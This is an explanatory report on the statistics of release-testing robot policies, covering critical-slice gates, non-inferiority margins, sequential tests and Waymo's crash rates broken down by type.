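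The gain in precision depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the real and simulated results of matched trials. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $M$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of a single real result. With $\rho = 0.9$, 20 real trials are worth about 105. With $\rho = 0.1$, they are still worth only about 20, and a tester who trusts the simulator fully by setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the estimate worse.

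A simulator that makes the estimate of a policy's success rate much more precise may not make the estimate of its harm rate any more precise. When Peng and colleagues compared a real Franka arm with its simulation, success rates correlated closely but violation rates hardly correlated at all. These correlations are between averages, and single rollouts probably agree less well.

The method also fails when a hazard is missing from the simulator and too rare to appear in the real trials. Suppose a knife slips in the real gripper in 1 percent of trials but never slips in simulation. There is an 82 percent chance that 20 real trials contain no slip. In that case, the simulated and real slip counts are both zero, so the combined estimate and its calculated standard error are also zero.

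Using the simulator to decide where to run the real trials is safer. The tester can use simulated harm rates as the first guess in Neyman allocation, or use the robot's simulated failures to shape the proposal distribution for importance sampling. If the simulator is wrong, the tester wastes some trials, but the final estimate still comes from the real robot.

### Slices that nobody listed

All these methods assume that the tester knows which situations to distinguish. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a dataset's labels omit an important distinction. They found performance differences of up to 20 percent on medically important subgroups and tried three ways of detecting them.

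The most direct way to find unlisted risky slices is to have an expert name and label more subgroups in the test data before looking at the results. Labels of this kind showed that a network that detected 98.1 percent of hip fractures on X-rays detected only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones. This method works only for subgroups that the expert thinks of, and the tables of distances, tools and task stages for robots have the same limitation.

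An expert can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a network that detects collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network had apparently learned to recognise the tube. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test already had a drain.

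A robot could learn a similar shortcut. If everyone in its training videos wears a white lab coat, it may keep its distance from lab coats instead of people. It would then do well on the slice "person within one metre" when tested in the same laboratory, but it might ignore a cook in a dark jumper. Someone watching videos of the collisions might spot the pattern, but only if the test included enough collisions with people in other clothes.

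The third method searches for subgroups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by the network's internal representation of them, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means, and then looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For the collapsed lungs, 17 percent of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster, so the clustering nearly separated images with and without drains on its own. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. The method works only if the network represents the important difference, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

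For a robot, a tester could cluster the policy's internal signals in the seconds before each contact. Searching over recorded conditions such as lighting, clothing and object type gives results that are easier to interpret, such as "dark sleeves and a handheld object", which another tester can reproduce. Kim and colleagues' sampling method also gives readable results, because it shows which names or numbers make failure more likely.

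### Why finding failures doesn't give their frequency

Adversarial search looks for failures directly. A program changes the scene, runs the policy and uses the result to choose a harder scene, perhaps by moving a simulated hand a centimetre closer each time. This can uncover a dangerous situation that random testing would miss, and a developer can fix the failure without knowing how common the situation is.

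The share of failures in such a search is a poor estimate of how often the robot fails in use. Suppose a program tries 500 scenes and finds 60 collisions. The robot's collision rate in use isn't necessarily 12 percent, because the program kept returning to scenes that resembled earlier failures. The 60 collisions may all be small variations on one hand position that occurs once in a million rollouts, or one that occurs every day. A more persistent search would find more collisions even if the policy stayed the same.

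A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Dietrich and colleagues point out that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the conditions in which a system fails. For example, a search could run every trial with a hand in front of the robot and none with a hand behind it.

Their own method uses the search only to mark out a dangerous region. A second stage then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, where the weights are valid because the tester knows the sampling probabilities.

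### Testing a discovered slice again

An automatic search can also flag slices that aren't dangerous. Suppose a policy has a 2 percent chance of a harmful event in every situation, and a program examines 200 possible slices with 50 rollouts each. Each slice has about a 1.8 percent chance of producing at least four harmful events, which is an observed rate of 8 percent or more. So on average, three or four of the 200 slices will appear, by chance, at least four times as dangerous as they are.

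An ordinary significance test on the same rollouts doesn't solve this problem, because the program chose the slice for its bad result. For the same reason, even when a slice is more dangerous than average, its measured rate tends to be too high. The tester should write down the definition of the slice, such as "dark sleeves within half a metre", and then run new rollouts that meet it. If the true rate is 2 percent, 50 new rollouts will contain one harmful event on average, and the chance of four or more is again only 1.8 percent.

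If the developer retrains the policy on the discovered failures, those rollouts are no longer an independent test. The new policy may have learned the particular hand positions in them without becoming safer around other people in dark sleeves. The tester needs new trials that fit the same description but use different people or dummies, positions and objects. The tester should also repeat the search, because retraining can create failures that the old policy never had.

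## How is a rule that blocks regressions on critical slices set up?

A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding from test results whether a new policy may replace the old one. Software companies use such rules routinely, but according to *ROBOGATE*, robotics had no established equivalent in early 2026. The hardest part of designing one is deciding whether an update should pass when the test finds no regression, or only when the test is large enough to rule one out. These two standards lead to very different decisions when harmful events are rare.

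### Seven steps to a verdict

The developer of a kitchen robot might build a gate in this order:

1. Name the critical slices, such as "person within one metre" and "sharp tool in the gripper".
2. Define the harmful events in each slice. Contact above 140 newtons may suit a bare gripper, but any contact should count when the robot holds a knife.
3. Set two limits for each slice. The ceiling is the highest harm rate that the developer will accept from any policy. The non-inferiority margin is the largest rise over the old policy that the developer will accept.
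4. Write down the number of rollouts, the starting states and the statistical test, and keep to them once results come in.
5. Run the old and new policies alternately from the same starting states. The person scoring shouldn't know which policy is running.
6. Apply the rule. The old policy stays in place unless the new one passes.
7. Record every exception, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

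With only a ceiling of 1 percent, an update could make a very safe policy much worse, raising its harm rate from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, and still pass. If the rule used only a margin, an update to a dangerous policy could pass while being about as dangerous as the old one.

A margin is easier to choose when it is converted into a number of harmful events, because the people who work next to the robot can judge that number more easily than a percentage. In the invented update, a person is nearby in 4,000 of every 100,000 rollouts, so a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 20 extra harmful events.

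The gate also needs a minimum success rate, because a robot can avoid all harm by never moving. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) first scored a simulated safety filter only by the violations it prevented. The filter prevented 98 to 100 percent of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding whole actions, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

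The test plan has to specify the neural network and the software that runs with it. The same network can move a robot differently if the software that converts its outputs into commands uses different settings. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) recommends treating two deployments as different policies when such settings differ, even if their weights match. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise recommends assessing the policy together with its image processing, safety monitor and backup controller. A change to any of these would require a new test.

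Some results will be inconclusive, so the gate needs options besides yes and no. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system for managing successive versions of a policy, with four options: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. The system records each trial's safety issues and any regression against the previous policy, and a human operator has to confirm a deployment or rollback. The same record can include exceptions, such as when the old policy has a worse fault and the developer releases an update even though it failed the gate. If exceptions become common, either the limits are wrong or the developer is ignoring them.

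### "No worsening found" and "worsening ruled out"

A simple gate blocks an update only if the test finds a statistically significant worsening. Call this the alarm rule. The alternative, the margin rule, accepts an update only if the test rules out a worsening larger than the margin. If $\hat h$ is a measured harm rate, $n$ the number of rollouts per policy and $m$ the margin, the margin rule requires

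$$\hat h_{\text{new}} - \hat h_{\text{old}} + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat h_{\text{new}}(1-\hat h_{\text{new}}) + \hat h_{\text{old}}(1-\hat h_{\text{old}})}{n}} < m .$$

The left-hand side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in harm. This formula is unreliable when there are only a few events, and it gives an upper limit of zero when there are none, so small tests need a more exact method. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a cheaper or gentler treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one.

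The next table shows how often two updates would pass each rule, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The harmful update raises the rate of harmful events near people from 0.5 to 2 percent, as in the invented example, and the harmless one leaves it at 0.5 percent. The calculation uses Fisher's exact test for the alarm rule and a score test for the margin rule. The score test handles small counts better than the formula above.

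| Rollouts near people, per policy | Harmful update, alarm rule | Harmful update, margin rule | Harmless update, alarm rule | Harmless update, margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 400 | 52% | under 1% | 99% | 22% |
| 2,460 | under 1% | under 1% | 97% | about 80% |

With 40 rollouts per policy, the alarm rule passes nearly every update. Even if the old policy had no harmful events, the new one would need at least five for the difference to be significant. This gives developers who want updates to pass a reason to test less. The margin rule encourages more testing, because almost no update passes it on a small test.

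### How many rollouts does a gate need?

The ceiling is the easier limit to check. If the true harm rate were 0.5 percent, the chance of $n$ independent rollouts without a harmful event would be $0.995^n$. This falls to 5 percent at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 598 ,$$

so 598 event-free rollouts support a rate below 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. A ceiling of 0.1 percent needs 2,995. A policy has to be much safer than the ceiling to pass reliably, since one with a true rate of 0.1 percent would get through 598 rollouts without an event only 55 percent of the time. A plan that allows one event is more forgiving but needs about 950 rollouts.

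The margin takes more work because both policies' rates are uncertain. Suppose both have a true harm rate $h$ of 0.5 percent, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise of 0.5 points. The number of rollouts per policy is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2h(1-h)}{m^2} \approx 2{,}460 .$$

The value 1.645 comes from the 95 percent confidence level, and 0.842 comes from the 80 percent chance of passing, called power. At a minute per rollout, testing both policies on this one slice takes 82 hours. Halving the margin would quadruple the time. Neyman allocation doesn't help, because it only moves trials from one slice to another.

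A continuous measure can considerably reduce the number of rollouts needed. If peak contact force varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 20 newtons, ruling out a 5-newton rise in its average takes about 200 rollouts per policy. However, a policy can cause more of the rare hard impacts without raising the average peak force, so this test can only supplement a count of harmful events.

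### Matched starting states

If both policies start from the same states, the tester can count how many pairs of rollouts end in each of four outcomes (both succeed, both fail, only the old policy succeeds, or only the new one does) instead of comparing two rates. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of paired design with 14 policies in simulation, but it changed the world between paired rollouts rather than the policy.

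Each of their 8,000 cases consists of two rollouts by the same policy. In one, the scene follows its normal course. In the other, the simulator repeats the same actions up to a certain moment and then changes something, for example by moving the target object or shifting the camera. These are the counts for MolmoAct2, the policy that succeeded most often after a change:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
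|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the change** | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| **Fails without the change** | 264 | 1,309 |

The success rate fell from 80.3 to 66.9 percent. In a release test, the rows would stand for the old policy and the columns for the new one, and the 1,336 cases would be negative flips.

If the change made no difference, lost and gained successes would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The exact McNemar test calculates how improbable a split as uneven as 1,336 to 264 would then be. With $L$ lost and $G$ gained successes in $N$ pairs, the standard error of the change in success rate is

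$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L-G)^2}{N}} ,$$

or 0.48 percentage points here. Two unmatched sets of 8,000 rollouts with the same success rates would have a standard error of 0.69 points. Matching was therefore worth about as much as doubling the size of the test.

The four counts can also show changes that the success rate hides. In a separate test with 1,000 camera shifts, the HiMem-WAM policy's success rate went from 72.5 to 72.6 percent, but the policy lost 66 successes and gained 67. SmolVLA's success rate fell by 11.0 points, the smallest drop of all 14 policies, but it had succeeded in only 26.1 percent of the unchanged cases, and it failed in more than half of those after the changes.

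Matching will probably help less when a developer compares two policies. Zhang and colleagues paired rollouts that share every action up to the change, whereas two policies diverge from their first movement. On a physical robot, the starting states also match only approximately. For rare harmful events, matching saves trials only if the same situations are dangerous for both policies. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their harmful events in matched rollouts, the developer needs roughly $2{,}460 \times (1-\rho)$ pairs. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 1,230 pairs, but uncorrelated events give no saving.

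### Ten or twenty slices at once

Every additional slice is another chance of a wrong verdict. Suppose a gate uses the alarm rule on 20 independent slices, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that a harmless update triggers at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 ,$$

so the gate stops 64 percent of harmless updates. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the slices, leaving 0.25 percent for each. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, but it more than doubles the number of rollouts needed to detect a regression such as the one in the invented update. Holm's method, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare policies, is slightly less strict. It tests the most significant result against 5 percent divided by 20, the next against 5 percent divided by 19, and so on.

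The margin rule doesn't need this correction. An update has to pass on every slice, so one with a worsening beyond the margin on any slice has at most a 5 percent chance of release, however many slices there are. The cost falls on good updates instead. With ten independent slices and 80 percent power on each, an acceptable update passes all ten with a probability of

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 .$$

To pass 80 percent of acceptable updates, the developer would need about 98 percent power on each slice. That requires about 5,300 rollouts of each policy on each slice, or 106,000 in total. At one minute per rollout, that is 74 days of continuous testing.

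The simplest solution is to use fewer critical slices. With three slices at 80 percent power each, 51 percent of acceptable updates pass. The developer can still report results for the other slices without letting them block a release.

Pooling related slices also reduces the number of rollouts each one needs. Ten sharp tools can form one slice with 2,460 rollouts per policy, or 246 per tool. But pooling can hide a regression with one tool, just as an average score can. If the harm rate with one of the ten tools rises from 0.5 to 5 percent, the pooled rate rises by only 0.45 percentage points, which is within the margin. The plan should therefore require a follow-up test with new rollouts if the number of harmful events with any single tool reaches a preset threshold.

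### Stopping a test early

In an ordinary test, the tester finishes all the planned rollouts before drawing a conclusion. Checking after each batch and stopping at the first favourable result would raise the chance of a false pass. Sequential tests allow repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* introduces one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets.

The test starts with an evidence score of $X_0 = 1$. Each time both policies have run once, it updates the score:

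$$X_{n+1} = \bigl(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr)\,X_n .$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two results on a scale from 0 to 1. The stake $\xi_n$ is also between 0 and 1, and the tester may use only earlier results to choose it. With a stake of 0.5, the score grows by half if only the new policy succeeds, halves if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The tester declares the new policy better when the score reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough at this stake, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$.

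If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5 percent, no matter how often the tester checks it.

*Beyond Binary Success* applied N-SCORE to existing results from five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. It tested whether policies trained first on many tasks and then on one were better than policies trained on that task alone. These are the numbers of rollouts needed, counting both policies:

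| | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded rollouts | 500 | 2,000 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure only | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit for subtasks | 286 | 598 |

Even with partial credit, one task in each setting remained undecided after all its rollouts. The undecided simulated task used 400 of the 598 rollouts, and the other four used 198 in total. When rollouts were scored only as success or failure, an earlier sequential test called STEP needed somewhat fewer rollouts than N-SCORE, using 376 and 1,280 in the two settings.

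The error guarantee requires independent trials under the same distribution of conditions. It no longer holds if someone rearranges the laboratory halfway through, as happened during Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test.

These savings apply to tests of whether a policy is better, whereas a gate must show that harm hasn't risen by more than a margin. The same kind of bet works for this if the difference in the formula is replaced by $h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} + m$, where $m$ is the margin and $h$ is 1 for a rollout with a harmful event and 0 otherwise. But with a margin of 0.005, a pair without a harmful event raises the score by at most half a percent, so the score needs about 600 such pairs in a row to reach 20. If both policies have a harm rate of 0.5 percent, even the best constant stake needs about 2,650 pairs on average, slightly more than the fixed test.

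A sequential test is therefore more useful for graded measures such as peak force, or for rejecting bad updates quickly. For example, a ceiling test that allows no harmful events can stop at the first one. A policy with a 2 percent harm rate would fail it after 50 rollouts on average.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Reinforcement learning researchers developed a similar rule about a decade ago. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, a developer limits the probability of accepting a policy that performs below a set threshold. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the idea to a driving policy:

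$$\text{adopt the new policy only if}\quad \rho^{\text{lower}}_{\text{new}} > \hat\rho_{\text{old}} .$$

Here $\hat\rho_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's estimated average reward, and $\rho^{\text{lower}}_{\text{new}}$ is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's. As under the margin rule, the old policy stays unless the evidence favours the new one. This rule is stricter than the margin rule because the new policy has to be better, not just about as good. But it is too lenient in one respect, because it treats the old policy's estimate as exact.

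Developers can often estimate the new policy's performance from recordings of the old one by using importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. This could avoid many dangerous trials, but it works only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. If the old arm always stopped beside a hand, its recordings can't show what happens when the new one keeps moving. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that developers must reconsider the assumptions behind this method's guarantees when conditions change over time.

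High confidence can also be hard to achieve. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its own method with high-confidence policy improvement, which it ran at confidence levels of 10 percent or even zero.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) explains that the 2017 paper's own method makes the new policy copy the old one wherever data are scarce. For a kitchen robot, this would mean keeping the old behaviour near people until there are enough data from those situations. This method suits a gate for critical slices better than the original rule, because average reward can hide a regression on a dangerous slice just as average success can. A developer who uses the original rule should calculate a separate bound for each critical slice.

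### Choosing a version by its average gain

Some systems that retrain robots automatically use a much weaker rule. *SEES* (2026) describes one that finds the skills a simulated robot fails at most often and trains the policy further on them. The system saves four versions during training and tests them and the pre-update policy on the selected skills, with five runs from each of five starting states per skill. It adopts the version with the largest average gain if that gain is above zero.

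This rule has no confidence bound. Suppose training changed nothing, the system tests one skill, and the true success rate is 50 percent. With 25 independent runs per version, at least one of the four saved versions would still score higher than the original about 75 percent of the time.

The rule also doesn't block updates that cause regressions outside the tasks it checks. In the tests on LIBERO, the system recorded results on previously selected tasks and on the whole suite, but a decline in either couldn't block an update. In the second round of training on RoboCasa365, the success rate of GR00T N1.5 fell from 56.2 to 54.5 percent on single-skill tasks while it rose on both groups of multi-step tasks. If each single-skill figure comes from 900 rollouts, the drop is smaller than its standard error of 2.3 points, so it may be due to chance.

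The rule is reasonable for its purpose. A bad version does little harm in simulation, later rounds can correct it, and all the averages were higher after three rounds than before training. The rule would be a poor way to decide whether to release a new version on a robot that works near people.

### Does a strict gate block too much progress?

A gate that stops good updates also delays their benefits, including any safety improvements. Qin and colleagues studied this problem in simulation. Their gate estimated each candidate's reward from rollouts not used in training and compared it with the current version's. It blocked all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately degraded, but it also rejected 22.5 percent of the candidates without such damage. With only 12 degraded versions, the true detection rate could still be as low as 78 percent, and the researchers note that their calibration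 nearly guaranteed that the gate would block all 12. The gate also used overall reward and did not check for harm in separate slices.

A stricter gate might reject even more good updates. This matters most if the gate runs after every training step, because a rejected version might have led to a better one later. But adopting every update is also risky. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, reports that further training in PlayWorld, a system that trains policies inside a learned simulator, can eventually reduce success on the real robot.

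The developer can avoid most of this conflict by separating training from release. Training can continue from a version that failed the gate, as long as that version doesn't run near people. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of software agents, proposes a similar compromise, with strict release rules for high-impact tools and looser ones for agents that can only read information.

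A developer can also release an update for some slices only. In the invented example, the robot could use the new policy when nobody is near, where it is better, and the old one when somebody is, where it is safer. This would give an overall success rate of 93.6 percent and a harm rate of 0.116 percent, compared with 93.4 and 0.176 percent for the new policy alone. The robot would need a reliable way to detect people, and the developer would have to test what happens when someone walks in while the arm is moving and the policies switch.

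### Can developers tune a policy to the gate?

A policy exactly at the margin has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer submits ten such policies, each with a new test, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The record should therefore include failed attempts, and the plan should limit the number of attempts per developer.

Reusing the same starting states creates another problem, because each round of retraining and testing can fit the policy more closely to them. *SEES* shows one way to prevent this. Its LIBERO experiments split each task's 50 starting states into 20 for training, 5 for approving updates in each of three rounds, and 15 kept sealed until the final test. A hardware lab can do something similar by having someone outside the development team choose new positions for the dummy hand before each test.

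### Outdated tests and gradual decline

A fixed test can also go out of date. In Qi and colleagues' study, programs written for the original policy's failures missed many of the retrained policy's failures. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends adding new incidents to the regression tests. But if the whole test changes with every release, nobody can compare results over time. The developer should keep some of the starting states fixed for comparison, replace the rest, and run both policies on all of them.

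Small regressions can accumulate even if every update passes. With a margin of 0.5 points, four successive releases could raise a harm rate from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. This worst case is unlikely with large tests, since an update that adds exactly 0.5 points has a 5 percent chance of passing. But an update that adds 0.3 points passes about 22 percent of the time when the test uses 2,460 rollouts per policy.

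Comparing each new policy with a fixed reference policy, such as the first release, keeps the margin from resetting at every update. The reference has to run in the same test session as the new policy, because its old results may reflect a different camera position or a less worn gripper. If the reference policy can't run on new hardware, the absolute ceiling still limits the total decline.

### Releasing to a few robots first

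After an update passes the gate, a developer can install it on a few robots before the rest. *Who Improves the Robot?* treats even these restricted trials as a form of release that needs its own authorisation. The new policy can also run in shadow mode at first, computing movements that the robot doesn't carry out. This can reveal obvious errors at no risk, but it can't show how people or objects would react to the movements.

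A limited deployment exposes fewer people, but it is a slow and potentially harmful way to measure a rare risk. Suppose ten robots each run 200 rollouts a day, with a person nearby in 4 percent of them. It would take about a month to collect 2,460 rollouts near people. If the true harm rate there were 2 percent, about 49 of them would contain a harmful event. The developer should therefore test with a dummy first and decide in advance how many harmful events will end the deployment.

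Switching back to the old policy also depends on noticing the regression. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, an automatic detector caught nine of twelve regressions after release. It missed all three in one run.

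## Where are robots already judged by slice?

Developers of self-driving cars have tested new software situation by situation for years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes data on its crashes by type, city and severity. Safety standards for robot arms and humanoids cover hazards one at a time, but they don't require developers to test whether a new policy is more dangerous than the one it replaces.

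### Rerunning old scenarios after an update

A regression suite for a self-driving car is a set of simulated traffic situations that the current software handles correctly. After changing the software, the developer reruns them all, and every failure is a negative flip. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) lists regression tests among the ways the industry uses simulation for safety. By then, Waymo had driven 5 million miles on public roads and 5 billion in simulation. Neither Waymo's simulator nor Uber's produced realistic images, so they could test how the software drove but not whether it recognised a pedestrian.

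*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite for two driver-assistance functions, one that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and one that keeps the car in its lane. The team, which includes engineers from General Motors, combined seven vehicle models with 22 driving scenarios and kept 224 test cases, all of which passed before any update. A case fails if the gap to the car ahead drops below 20 metres or the car strays more than a metre from its proper position in the lane.

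Running the whole suite takes about 59 hours. To save time, Bombarda and colleagues rank the cases by how close each came to failing before the update. A case in which the gap shrank to 21 metres runs before one in which it never fell below 60. For some of the five updates they tested, running only the most critical cases found 95.6 percent of the failures and saved up to 4 hours. The average across all five updates was 78.8 percent of failures found, with up to 3.3 hours saved. For a safety release, saving a few hours of computing doesn't seem worth missing about one failing case in five.

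The ranking also assumes that cases that were close to failing before the update are still the most likely to fail after it. Bombarda and colleagues found that the method works best for small, incremental updates. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour less predictably. For a learned policy, the ranking is a sensible way to order tests, but not to decide which ones to skip.

Waymo states on its safety page that it checks every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release. The page includes a detailed comparison with human drivers, but it doesn't give the criteria or compare one release with the next.

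### Waymo's crashes by type and severity

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car.

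| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The overall figure for injuries hides large differences between types of crash. The next table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The 95 percent Poisson intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the expected number as exact.

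| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
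| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides crashes from 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving into eleven types, with separate rows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A robot developer would need the same kind of table for contacts near people.

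Waymo's cars have rear-end injury crashes at about half the human rate, but these make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 percent of those expected with human drivers. The share is higher because other types of crash fell even further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, explains how share and rate are related. A robot developer who reports that half of all harmful events happen near people should also report the number of harmful events per rollout near people.

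### Matching the human drivers to the same streets

Waymo's passengers often want to go to the busier parts of a city, so comparing its taxis with the citywide average for human drivers would make them look worse than they are. To correct for this, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 20 percent of their miles in the centre, so their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70 percent of its miles in the centre, the human average reweighted to that mix is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 4 would be worse than the original human average but better than the reweighted one. Recalculating two robot policies' averages with one agreed deployment mix makes the same correction.

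The correction covers location but not time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favourable to Waymo.

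Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent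 in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers.

The San Francisco result falls far short of the 90 percent reduction Waymo reports there, but that number covers only injury crashes and includes later years. Across all four cities, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

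### Slices that are still too small

Even with 271 million miles of driving, some slices contain very little data. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta because it had none there. At the human rate, it would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over its 8.6 million miles in the city. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would still have had a 15 percent chance of having none.

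The comparison for head-on collisions in which an airbag opened is also uncertain. Waymo had 9, compared with an expected 13. By the same Poisson calculation, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 68 percent lower to 31 percent higher than the human rate. Waymo doesn't mark this difference as statistically significant. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

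Deaths have no category of their own yet, although the figures for serious injuries include them. According to RAND Corporation calculations summarised by Fadaie, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that the rate is 20 percent lower would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026. A larger improvement could be shown much sooner.

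The biggest gap in Waymo's evaluation, if used as a release gate, is that it pools all software releases. Waymo says splitting the miles by release would make each comparison less precise. But with pooling, millions of miles from older releases could mask a regression in the newest one.

Subtracting the March 2026 edition of Waymo's figures from the June edition gives a rough result for one quarter. In those 50.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 2 injury crashes with motorcyclists, after 6 in the previous 220.6 million, so the rate rose by about 45 percent. But even at the old rate, about 40 percent of quarters with this mileage would have two or more such crashes. Later corrections to older reports could also affect the difference between the two editions. So even 50 million miles of driving in three months is too little to show whether Waymo's latest software is worse near motorcyclists.

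According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Others say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers the second point with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. That is close to the 92 percent reduction relative to all cars, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

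Koopman's objection is harder to answer with crash data. A taxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything, and the incident then wouldn't appear in any row of the table. As in the mug example, the harm goes unrecorded, so dividing crashes into finer slices wouldn't reveal it.

A more practical problem, according to IIHS, is that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The study attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, another robotaxi company, but had no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. If a robot developer published only a count of injuries, readers couldn't calculate an injury rate either.

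### Does scenario-based testing have a statistical foundation?

Crash statistics are available only after cars are on the road, so before release developers rely heavily on scenario-based testing. They run the software through selected dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that this method still leaves several basic questions open, including when to stop testing and how much risk remains after the software passes every scenario.

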